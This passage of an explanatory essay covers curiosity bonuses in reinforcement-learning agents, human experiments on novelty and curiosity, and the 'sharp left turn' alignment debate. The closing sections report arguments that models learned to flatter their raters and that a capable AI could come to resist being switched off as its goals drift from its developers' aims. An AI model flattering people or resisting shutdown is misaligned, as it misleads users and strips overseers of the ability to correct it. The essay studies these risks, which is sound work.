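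An experiment with a language model suggests the opposite. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes hypotheses from evidence gathered by an agent. The agent played a text game in which it could water seeds to grow plants and feed the plants to animals. The researchers compared rewarding it for prediction error, for learning progress, and for learning progress averaged over six kinds of event. They then measured how much the resulting hypotheses improved predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than having no hypotheses.

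For growing a plant, the error reward scored 0.62, the averaged progress reward 0.42 and random action 0.34. The plain progress reward scored −0.07, so its hypotheses made predictions slightly worse. The agent with that reward mostly walked up to objects, and its hypotheses explained little else. Levy and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates, since they measured progress one event at a time. They also rewarded the size of any change in the prediction, whether it got better or worse, so an unstable hypothesis could earn as much reward as a good one.

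Suppose the agent's prediction for the coin is slightly off, giving heads a probability of 0.6. Its squared error is 0.16 for heads and 0.36 for tails. If it compares its errors on consecutive tosses and counts any change as progress, it earns 0.2 whenever the two tosses differ, or 0.1 on average. By the third push, it earns only 0.0625 from the door, so it would go back to the coin. If it lost reward whenever its accuracy fell, the gains and losses would cancel out.

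The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Learning Progress Monitoring trains a network to estimate the expected old error, which smooths out much of the noise, and it subtracts reward when predictions get worse. The game that Levy and colleagues used gave error an unusual advantage. Harder events had longer descriptions, to which a language model assigns lower probability, so the error reward automatically led the agent to them. The researchers do not expect this in more complex worlds, and they did not test the rewards with a noisy television. Their averaged version of progress did better than plain progress, but people had defined its six kinds of event by hand. Progress therefore seems the right reward when an agent can measure it well, and error may be better in a world with little noise.

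Rewarding an agent for any change in belief can favor learning less, even without noise. Viteri and colleagues imagine 16 equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts. An agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one by one and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total change in the probabilities it gives to the worlds. Learning all four at once raises the probability of one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to zero, for a reward of 1.875. Each fact learned separately rules out half the remaining worlds and gives a reward of 1, so learning three gives 3. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem, because learning all four facts gives 4 bits and learning three gives 3 bits.

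Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rises whenever exploration strictly improves by their definition, but they also show that in some worlds no algorithm can calculate such a score for every possible way of behaving.

### Bonuses that outweigh the task

Even a bonus that looks small can keep an agent from its task. Suppose an agent earns 0.01 for every step it spends at a television, and values a reward 1 per cent less for each step it is delayed. Watching forever is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. A task reward of 1 that lies 100 steps away and ends the game is worth only 0.37, so the agent stays at the television. The task reward would have to be about 2.7 to draw it away. A bonus that started at 0.01 and faded would do no harm.

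Game points and curiosity bonuses can also need different treatment over time. In the random network distillation study, agents did much better on *Montezuma's Revenge* when the researchers made them value points further into the future, but scores got worse when the researchers did the same for the bonus. The agents also counted future bonuses from beyond the end of a game, but not future points. If future points counted too, an agent could collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose and keep repeating this.

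Animals can also put curiosity ahead of need, like the hungry rats that explored an unfamiliar space before eating. But a rat gets hungrier the longer it explores, so it eventually eats. The weight on a machine's curiosity bonus usually stays fixed, and the task reward does not grow when the agent neglects it. An engineer can reduce the weight during training, as Dai and colleagues did with language models, but has to decide when.

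### Losing the way back

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore, the program that records places and returns to them, to prevent two failures that they blamed for the poor results of earlier bonuses. One is detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start each game between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, collecting the bonus as it goes, then wanders by chance into the eastern one and explores all of it. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the path that leads there. It may also have forgotten the route, since neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. Restoring the bonus slowly would not necessarily help, because the same thing could happen again.

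Derailment happens when the agent is still drawn to a distant place but cannot reach it reliably. Learning programs take some random actions to discover new things, but on a long, precise route a single one can be fatal. If 1 per cent of actions are random and a route takes 300 exact steps, the agent completes it without a random action about 5 per cent of the time.

Go-Explore addresses this by returning to a situation it has reached before without taking any random actions, and exploring only after it arrives. It reduces each picture of the game to a grid of 11 by 8 grey squares, so that similar situations count as one, and records how it reached each one. In its basic form, it returns by resetting the simulated game to a saved moment. A separate training stage then teaches an agent to succeed without the resets. A robot in a building cannot restore the building to an earlier state, so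 it would need a reliable way to travel back.

Animals have that problem too, and some deal with it well. In 1989, David Eilam and Ilan Golani described how rats in an unfamiliar space choose a home base and make repeated trips out from it. The rats remember the layout, so they can return along a familiar path without needing a reward for novelty at every step. An animal may well still forget a good place or lose interest in it.

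### Attraction to danger

The agents that jumped over a moving skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* also moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!* During one game, many peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, presumably because such moments are rare.

The agents also had less reason to avoid death than an animal has. In the earlier study of surprise, Burda and colleagues described death as an event "to be avoided only if it is boring." They later compared their agents with a player who attempts a tricky jump to reach a secret room. She would be too cautious to try if a failed jump meant that she could never discover anything again, but she only has to replay the boring beginning of the game. For the same reason, the researchers let the bonus continue across games, and agents trained on the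 bonus alone found more rooms as a result.

Punishing damage can create the opposite problem. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot searching for survivors after a disaster. If it loses reward whenever it damages itself, it may learn not to search, because early exploration is much more likely to damage it than to find a survivor. In *Pitfall!*, where many actions carry small penalties, ordinary learning programs end up standing still or pacing near the start.

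Another test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* put agents in a maze where stepping on lava was fatal. Agents with Learning Progress Monitoring or a surprise bonus succeeded far more often than agents with the other bonuses. But a success rate doesn't measure how many agents died while learning, which would matter much more for a robot than in a simulation.

Young fur seals that play where sea lions hunt also run great risks for no immediate benefit. A closer parallel is the Thomson's gazelle, which will approach a cheetah and watch it. The gazelle can learn whether the cheetah is hunting, so watching is useful even when the event isn't rare. A gazelle also has only one life, and those that are too bold leave fewer descendants, so selection limits how bold gazelles become. A bonus for rarity sets no such limit on an agent that starts a new game after every death.

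### Agents that never stop exploring

A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that danger is not only a problem for badly designed bonuses. It concerns agents whose expected reward, in any world that a computer could simulate, is guaranteed to eventually approach the best still available from wherever they have ended up. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard if it does as well as anyone could in the trap.

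The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world earns close to the maximum possible reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with even a small fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. They accept that the word would be wrong for a chess program, which never had the ability, but argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many other abilities along with it.

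In the proof, the agent has tried something a certain number of times and then given it up for good. It cannot rule out a world exactly like its own so far, except that one more try would bring maximal reward forever. In that world, never trying again would be a permanent mistake, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying everything it keeps getting the chance to try. If an action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving unlimited tries is zero.

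One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out.

The theorem applies to three well-known theoretical agents, all of which keep exploring. One of them is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to set out, and its designers describe it as distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness. The theorem does not establish that every curious agent will destroy itself, or how soon an agent with the guarantee will. An agent whose bonus fades may stop exploring for good, and it then loses the guarantee.

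Cohen and colleagues show that it can be sensible to stop exploring. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and always gives 1 after that, but there is an even chance that the moment never comes. The agent values a reward 10 per cent less for each step it has to wait. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the button still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever work has dropped to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent is right to leave the button alone. This agent explores for the value of information, meaning the expected gain from better decisions minus the reward given up to find out, and stops when it would have to give up too much.

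No animal has the guarantee that the theorem requires, and every animal dies anyway. Animals inherit some of their caution from ancestors that survived, because a lineage can adapt to dangers that kill individuals. The bees rolled balls less as they grew older, which shows that a drive to explore can also weaken with age. A newly built agent has no such ancestors, so it lacks their caution unless its designers supply it in some other way.

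Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor choose what to do, and it becomes less likely to defer to the mentor over time. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a small simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore for themselves.

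Adult meerkats similarly make exploration safer for their pups. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in 2006 that adults bring young pups scorpions that are dead or have no sting, and introduce live ones as the pups grow. The pups still handle the scorpions themselves. Mentee depends completely on its mentor's judgement. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising them as dangerous.

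## Do people fall for the noisy television too?

People do not watch static for hours, but in the human experiment closest to the noisy television, they kept going back to a set of random pictures that earned them nothing. A preference for novelty explained their choices better than a preference for information did. In other experiments, people noticed whether they were learning, or looked for the knowledge most likely to be useful. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the people drawn to randomness had some reason to think something was hidden in it. Curiosity can also lead people to risk an electric shock.

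### Fifty random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze out of 61 pictures. A participant saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three disks below it to move to another. Six pictures formed a path to the three goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and the other 50 made up a random region. This region stood in for the noisy television, with the disks as its remote control. From the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture in the region. From any picture in the region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture.

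Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where the goals were. In practice everyone reached the same one, because the chance that the path would end at another was about one in 100 million. The researchers randomly set the value of that goal for each person, so people who found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, while those who found 4 already had the best goal. Of 63 recruits, two did not finish and four took more than three times as many actions as the average for their group. Excluding these six left 21 people with the 2-franc goal, 19 with the 3-franc goal and 17 with the 4-franc goal.

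Before they first found the goal, people learned to avoid the traps and spent a growing share of their time in the random region. Afterwards, the 2-franc group searched longer than the others and spent more of its time in the region. Its searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. Some of the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although they had nothing left to gain.

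Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that the 2-franc group's behaviour is partly sensible. These people knew that better prizes existed and could assume they were within reach. But the researchers argue that the group spent too long in the wrong region, since a simulated learner that sought information optimally stopped favouring it. The evidence that the searches did not shorten is also only moderate. It comes from 21 people who each searched four times, and the data favour no change over some change by a factor of 3.7.

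The 4-franc group is closer to an agent stuck at a television. Some of these people may have lost their way. When participants were later asked to draw the connections between pictures, at least three quarters got each link on the path right, but only 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. Leaving the region was easy, though, because the same disk led out of every random picture.

To find out what attracted people, the researchers fitted four learning programs to the participants' choices. One program rewarded novelty, one surprise and one information gain, and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. They fitted each program to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty program did best overall and within each group, and the information gain program came second. The novelty program predicted more than 40 per cent of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60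 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The program measured novelty by the share of all steps that a person had spent on a picture:

novelty = −log(share of steps spent on the picture)

The attraction lasts because a picture's novelty depends on its share of the steps. Suppose someone spends half their steps in the random region. Each of its 50 pictures gets 1 per cent of the steps, for a novelty of 4.6, while each of the eight other pictures gets about 6 per cent, for a novelty of 2.8. These figures are the same after 100 steps as after 10,000. A bonus based on the number of visits would eventually fade everywhere.

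Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that the novelty program may not reflect how people think. It has 27 adjustable numbers, and they regard it as a summary of thousands of clicks. It was also the best of only four candidates. In this maze, a person who reasons that the missing prizes must be somewhere new would behave much like one who enjoys new pictures.

In most places, seeking novelty is a good way to explore. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested 12 people in a maze of ten pictures and a goal, with no random region. The researchers calculated that random clicking would take about 10,000 actions to find the goal, but people took 118 on average. People had seen the pictures near the goal least, so looking for rare pictures led them towards it.

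People usually lose interest in static, but Modirshanechi and colleagues note that the region in their study was more like changing channels. People probably see every screen of static as the same thing, so it soon becomes familiar, whereas the 50 pictures were easy to tell apart.

### Learning progress and useful knowledge

Other experiments suggest that people avoid the trap, at least partly, by noticing whether they are getting better at something. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In three, a rule linked a monster's appearance to its food, and in the fourth the food was random. After 15 guesses on each family, people chose freely which family to play for another 250 rounds. The researchers told 196 people to learn as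 much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 to choose as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its rounds.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features vary and one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Food is random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

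People who had been told to learn spent the most time on the one family that nobody could learn. This made sense, because their instructions implied that there was something to learn about every family, and they did worst on this one. People who had not been told to learn gave it about a quarter of their time, as they would have by choosing at random, so the noise neither attracted them nor put them off.

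Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices. For 71 per cent of the people told to learn and 74 per cent of the rest, a model that combined the person's recent success rate with the change in that rate fitted better than a model with only one of them. Of the people who mainly followed their progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly preferred families where they made many mistakes. Following progress may have kept people away from the random family. But quick learners also make more progress, so they may only look as if they were following it.

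Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer with an activity while they were making progress. When they moved on, both novelty and expected progress affected which activity they chose next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same team reported that 102 four-year-olds also preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress. The activities in both studies had learnable patterns, so the results show that novelty and progress can work together, but not what happens when one of them leads to noise.

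Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the reward should depend on the size of a gain or loss in performance. They also argue that new experiments are needed to tell the competing measures apart. If people use an absolute measure, they could mistake chance swings for progress, as a crude learning program can when predicting coin tosses.

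Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, offer a reason why people might follow novelty in one place and something else in another. They ask what a sensible learner should want to know if knowing the right response to a thing pays off only when that thing comes up again. Let p be the chance that it will come up, h the number of past encounters with it, and γ the speed at which the learner masters it. The learner's confidence is 1 − e<sup>−γh</sup>, and the gain from one more encounter is roughly

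curiosity = p × γ × e<sup>−γh</sup>

Curiosity is highest for things the learner has never met if everything is equally likely to come up again, and for partly familiar things if familiar things are more likely to come up. The table shows both cases for γ = 0.5, with curiosity on an arbitrary scale.

| Past encounters | Confidence | Curiosity if everything is equally likely to return | Curiosity if likelihood rises in proportion to past encounters |
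|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who will normally be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. A job offer in Kakamega would reverse that.

The researchers tested the idea with 40 trivia questions. People could see each answer if they waited ten seconds, and would later be tested on ten of the questions, earning 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the test was more likely to include questions they felt confident about, and these people mostly looked up answers when they were moderately confident. The other group knew that every question was equally likely to be on the test, and they looked up more answers the less confident they were. The analysis covered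 253 people and left out those who had looked up every answer or none.

The results show that people look for useful knowledge, but the participants could earn money by knowing the answers, so their curiosity may not have changed. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately do not separate the two motives. Better evidence about curiosity comes from ratings people gave before they learned how the researchers would choose the ten questions. Both groups were then most curious when they were moderately confident of the answer, as the model predicts for a world where familiar things tend to come back.

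The model also helps to explain the random monsters. A learner can never master a random rule, so γ is zero and the learner should have no curiosity about it. But people have to estimate γ, and someone told to learn about all four families will probably guess that it is above zero. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites research by Liquin and Lombrozo suggesting that curiosity depends partly on expecting to learn something from further exploration. In the maze, the missing prizes had to be in places people had not yet visited, so the places they knew best were the least worth searching.

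The tasks also differed in their feedback. In the monster game, people learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could feel themselves improving, while the maze gave no sign of success until they reached a goal. The studies therefore do not contradict each other, because people may follow progress when they can measure it and novelty when they cannot. This does not explain why some people in the 4-franc group kept exploring when there was no better prize to find. Giving the same people both tasks would show whether those who follow progress in the monster game are also the quickest to leave the random region of the maze.

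### Curiosity at the price of a shock

People in the maze lost only time. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested whether curiosity would lead people to accept pain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study in a room with ten pens they could click to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some of them would shock. These students clicked about five pens, while the first group clicked about two red pens and one green.

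Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* points out that this could be a side effect of sampling the pens. Someone who wants to try one of each kind needs two clicks when the pens are marked, but may need several when they are not. Hsee and Ruan therefore gave every student in a second study ten pens of each colour. Students clicked 42 per cent of the yellow pens and 14 per cent of the red and green ones.

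Each yellow pen was like a small noisy television, because clicking one revealed little about the next. The same was true of the buttons marked with a question mark in a third study, which showed students 48 buttons on a screen. Some buttons were labelled as playing running water and some as playing nails on a chalkboard, while those with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, and those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with hidden pictures of unpleasant insects, people clicked less if they first had to predict how they would feel. This suggests that curiosity can make people act before they think about the consequences, and that thinking about the consequences makes them less likely to act on it.

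Boredom might explain why people clicked at all, but not why they preferred the yellow pens. Boredom is a more serious problem for another well-known experiment, in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with a button that gave them a shock. Wilson's team took the shocks as evidence that people dislike being alone with their thoughts. *Is thinking really aversive?*, a commentary on that study, points out that 57 per cent of participants never pressed the button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice.

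A later experiment offered people several strengths of shock, including an unpredictable one. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports no clear preference for the unpredictable shock, which counts against the idea that uncertainty itself attracts people. Many participants still said they had been curious, for example about how two of the shocks would compare. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they had already tried each strength. Curiosity about a sensation seems to fade once people have felt it, whereas each yellow pen gave them something new to find out.

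*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) compared curiosity with hunger. Participants, who had eaten nothing for at least two hours, watched a magic trick or saw a picture of food and rated how much they wanted the secret or the snack. They then saw a wheel of fortune that showed their chance of losing, which ranged from one in six to five in six. If they gambled and won, they might get the secret or the snack at the end of the experiment, but if they lost, they could expect a longer electric shock.

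In the first experiment, with 32 people, higher ratings made people more likely to gamble, whatever their chance of winning. Higher ratings multiplied the odds of accepting by almost the same factor for magic tricks (3.19) as for food (3.15). A second experiment, with 29 people, found no evidence that curious people underestimated their chance of losing, so they seem to have accepted the risk knowingly. Lau and colleagues then scanned the brains of 61 others, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. For both food and curiosity, people who took the gamble had more activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. Hunger had a stronger effect than curiosity in the scanner, perhaps because the longer preparation made people hungrier.

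The researchers set the shock at a level that each person found uncomfortable but not painful, and nobody received one during or after the task. Most participants still expected one, with 89 per cent of those asked rating their expectation at 3 or more out of 5. The striatum does more than process rewards, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge, so the scans do not prove that curiosity and hunger work in the same way. But the choices show that people will risk some discomfort for useless knowledge, much as they will for a snack.

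In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether people also pursue gene editing and new weapons partly out of curiosity, without enough thought for the risks. The pens are weak evidence for that, because weapons programmes need money and official approval, and the people who run them have plenty of time to think about the consequences.

### Misfire and overshoot

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the people who stayed in the random region with social media users, who scroll through endless new videos when they could be doing something more rewarding. The comparison has limits, because companies choose videos to suit each user, and videos that are funny or bring news of friends satisfy other drives besides curiosity. The maze pictures had no such appeal, which suggests that novelty alone can hold some people's attention for a while.

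Scrolling is largely a misfire, meaning it satisfies a drive without giving the benefit the drive was selected for. An animal that investigated new things usually learned something about places, foods or dangers that it would meet again. Someone who scrolls for an hour sees hundreds of new things, forgets most of them and will never need the rest. Mathematics is an overshoot. A mathematician's curiosity still produces knowledge and the ability to gain more, but far more than anyone needed to find food.

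The distinction depends on what counts as the benefit. If only descendants count, both pure mathematics and watching videos misfire, because proving a theorem usually leaves a person with no more descendants than watching a video does. Learning is a more useful measure, because curiosity raised fitness through learning. By that measure scrolling misfires only partly, since people do pick up recipes and news. Mathematics can misfire too. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, but amateurs went on trying. Like the people who kept guessing about the random monsters, they were attempting something impossible.

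Chess could be an overshoot or a misfire. As in mathematics, players learn a great deal and go on improving for years, but most of what they learn is about chess. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 review of studies of chess lessons found modest average gains in schoolwork and thinking skills, but almost none of the studies had compared chess with another new activity, so the gains may have come from the novelty of the lessons. If selection favoured curiosity because it builds skill of any kind, chess is an overshoot. If it favoured curiosity because skills learned in one setting usually help in another, chess is closer to a misfire, because it gives players the feeling of that benefit but little of the benefit itself. We lean towards calling it an overshoot, because players who stop improving tend to find the game less absorbing, which suggests that real learning is part of the reward.

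Video games are harder to classify, because one game can contain both. A puzzle game whose levels need new methods resembles chess. A game that sells boxes with random prizes is more like the yellow pens, because opening one box teaches the player almost nothing about the next. Designers can also give players signs of progress by making a character stronger while the player's own skill stays the same.

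Researchers could tell these cases apart better with a test than by the name of the activity. They could make one version of a game with a steady supply of new scenes and prizes but no way to improve, and another in which players can improve but see no new scenes or prizes. People who keep playing the first version are probably playing for novelty, and people who keep playing the second are probably playing to learn.

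## Does the human case show ability outrunning the goal it was selected for?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Developers hope that training gives a system the right goals as well as making it more capable. Some researchers expect that a very capable system's skills will keep working in situations unlike any in its training, but that its good behaviour will not. They describe this as abilities generalising further than alignment, and their main historical example is human evolution.

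The human case supports them in part. People can do far more than selection favoured, and many use their abilities in ways that leave them fewer descendants than they could have. But their drives still govern what they want to learn and do, and the human population has grown enormously. Humans are therefore good evidence that a learner can keep satisfying its drives after those drives stop serving their original purpose, but weaker evidence about how far, or how suddenly, an AI would depart from its developers' aims.

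### The argument from evolution

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that studies the dangers of AI, named the expected break the "sharp left turn". Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some system will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering far beyond what its training covered, much as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocketry. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time. The argument from evolution has five steps:

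1. Natural selection acted on fitness.
2. It gave animals drives that stood in for fitness, such as hunger, lust and curiosity, and no wish for fitness itself.
3. Learning under those drives built general ability in humans.
4. That ability works almost everywhere, including in conditions that no ancestor met.
5. The link between the drives and fitness held in ancestral conditions, which human ability has since changed.

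People can therefore become much more capable while serving fitness less well. Soares points out that they now understand what fitness is, but they still eat because they like food, and they invented condoms. If training gives an AI goals that stand in for its developers' aims, the AI might serve those aims only until it can change its surroundings.

The best-supported part is the explanation of why selection would install stand-ins. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of a squirrel, which could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring. But that plan needs a brain that understands winter, hunger and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had one. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for selection to find.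 Such urges respond to cues, so they can fail to serve their purpose. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. Samuelson and Swinkels's carrot example makes the same point in an economic model, where selection can adjust a taste more easily than it can supply knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training works similarly. Gradient descent adjusts a model's internal settings little by little to improve its score, and it strengthens whatever improves the score most easily. Their example is flattery. People rate a model's answers, and the ratings do not distinguish answers that help them from answers that only make them feel helped. Models have learned to flatter users, which has sometimes harmed people at risk of psychosis.

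Soares also offers a reason why ability should generalise better than goals. Experience corrects mistaken beliefs, whatever the believer wants. Someone building a hospital and someone building a bomb both need accurate chemistry, and both find out when their chemistry is wrong. Many different kinds of training therefore teach the same lessons about how to think. Goals get no comparable correction, because no failed experiment will show a competent bomb-maker that building bombs is a mistake. Greater ability may even work against alignment, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. A system that had learned to accept being switched off could therefore discover a reason to resist as it became more capable.

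That reasoning does not depend on the human case. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's post, criticizes readers for treating the idea as an observation about ability and alignment when Soares was proposing a mechanism. The analogy with evolution provides at most one historical case of that mechanism, which still needs an answer if the analogy fails.

### Curiosity's two roles in the argument

Most of the usual examples concern food and sex. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty food led ancestral people to eat well but now leads people to Oreos. In his account, a "technological upgrade" turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. But people could not refine sugar just by liking it. They had to learn about crystals, and later technologies required learning about hormones and transistors.

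Curiosity, like a sweet tooth, is a stand-in for fitness. It was also one source of the knowledge that let people satisfy their other drives without increasing their fitness. This makes the human case more worrying in one respect, because a curious species doesn't have to wait for its environment to change, as a species with only a sweet tooth would, before its drives stop serving fitness. It can make those changes itself.

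Curiosity also weakens some of Soares's evidence. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about fitness. He takes this as a sign that intelligence makes a mind want accurate beliefs and leaves its other goals alone. But selection gave people a drive to seek information, so their eagerness for accurate beliefs may be a product of selection, like their enjoyment of meals. The people who risked a shock to learn how a magic trick worked had no use for the answer. If the wish for truth is partly an evolved drive, its presence in clever humans doesn't show that every intelligent mind would have it.

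Soares's argument is stronger on what happens once people understand a drive. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that fully understood the benefits of an act would not need to enjoy it for its own sake. People now know roughly why curiosity evolved, and they can often judge whether a piece of knowledge will be useful, yet number theorists carry on regardless. Understanding a drive's purpose evidently does not make people adopt that purpose in place of the drive. If it did, we would have good reason to doubt Soares. The drive's persistence need not have bad results, though. It gave people both mathematics and endless scrolling, and only the scrolling looks like a failure to anyone who values learning.

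### Whether the drives lost their hold

The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), disputes the first step of the argument. He imagines a breeder who prefers light-coloured moths and starts with 100 of them, 36 with two copies of a gene for lightness, 48 with one copy and 16 with none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the gene for lightness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the other version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder selected for lightness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. In nature the trait selected for also changes. Birds caught the more visible moths, so selection favoured light peppered moths in England, then dark ones when soot blackened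 the cities, then light ones again when the air cleared.

Sotala concludes that we should expect evolved minds to pursue the specific things selection favoured, such as caring for children, and that they do. Selection's target changed over time, but a developer can hold the training target constant, so an AI should stick to its target even more reliably.

A critic in the discussion of the post replies that the moths changed colour for one constant reason, which was that better-hidden moths survived to breed. This seems right. The breeder wants a particular colour and would keep choosing it whatever the conditions, whereas natural selection favoured whichever colour left more descendants. Fitness is still the best short description of what happened, even though no animal had it as a goal.

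Sotala's evidence about behaviour is stronger. People limited their families long before modern contraception, which Soares and Yudkowsky treat as the point when human desires diverged from fitness. Foragers who must carry their children from camp to camp sometimes kill or abandon newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Farmers usually want more children, because their children can work. So the desire for sex alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants. People have always had separate desires to have children and to look after them, and have weighed these against their other wants. They still do. In a 2022 study, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. Sotala likewise thinks that people play computer games for reasons a hunter-gatherer would have understood, such as passing the time, enjoying a story and feeling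 competent.

The critic accepts all this but denies that it answers the argument, which is that the same drives now have different effects because the surroundings have changed, not that new drives appeared or old ones vanished. Sotala agrees with that version but rejects a stronger one, in which an AI trained towards a goal would depart from it so far that its behaviour became unrecognisable.

They then disagree about drives like curiosity. The critic argues that some drives, such as the one behind blinking, specify the behaviour almost completely, while others, such as the desire for knowledge, leave a person to work out what to do. When the facts change, such a drive can produce actions nobody has taken before. For most of history, the desire for knowledge led people to try unfamiliar plants, and later it led people to launch rockets. Someone who watched only the behaviour might think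 a new drive had appeared.

Sotala answers that people from the distant past would recognise the motive. The Polynesians' ancestors settled remote islands by long sea voyages, so they could have understood a story about two tribes racing to reach the moon. Babylonian mathematicians could solve quadratic equations by about 1600 BC and would probably have enjoyed modern mathematics. If an AI's drives carried over to new conditions in this way, he says, people would generally be happy with the result.

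The voyagers and mathematicians are good evidence that curiosity has persisted. But they would approve because they share the drive with us. In the analogy, the developers take the place of selection, so the question for them is whether the drive still produces what it was selected for. Whether a Babylonian would enjoy modern algebra doesn't affect how many children an algebraist has. Evidence that curiosity fades or turns into something else as people gain knowledge would count against Sotala, but there is little of it.

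His comfort about AI is justified only if developers chose the right drives to begin with, just as the curiosity that selection favored worked well for one way of life. A system that learns to classify pictures and keeps doing so does no harm, but one that has learned to please the people who rate it, and keeps doing that, has the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### Success by evolution's own measure

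Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the analogy supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that the test is how well humans score on fitness, and that they score extraordinarily well. There are about eight billion people and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of tens of thousands to one. Individual people may use contraception or never think about fitness, but selection built several overlapping drives, and enough of them lead enough people to reproduce. Cannell adds that if clever brains usually escaped their drives, we should find the ruins of other species that became intelligent and stopped breeding, and none have been found.

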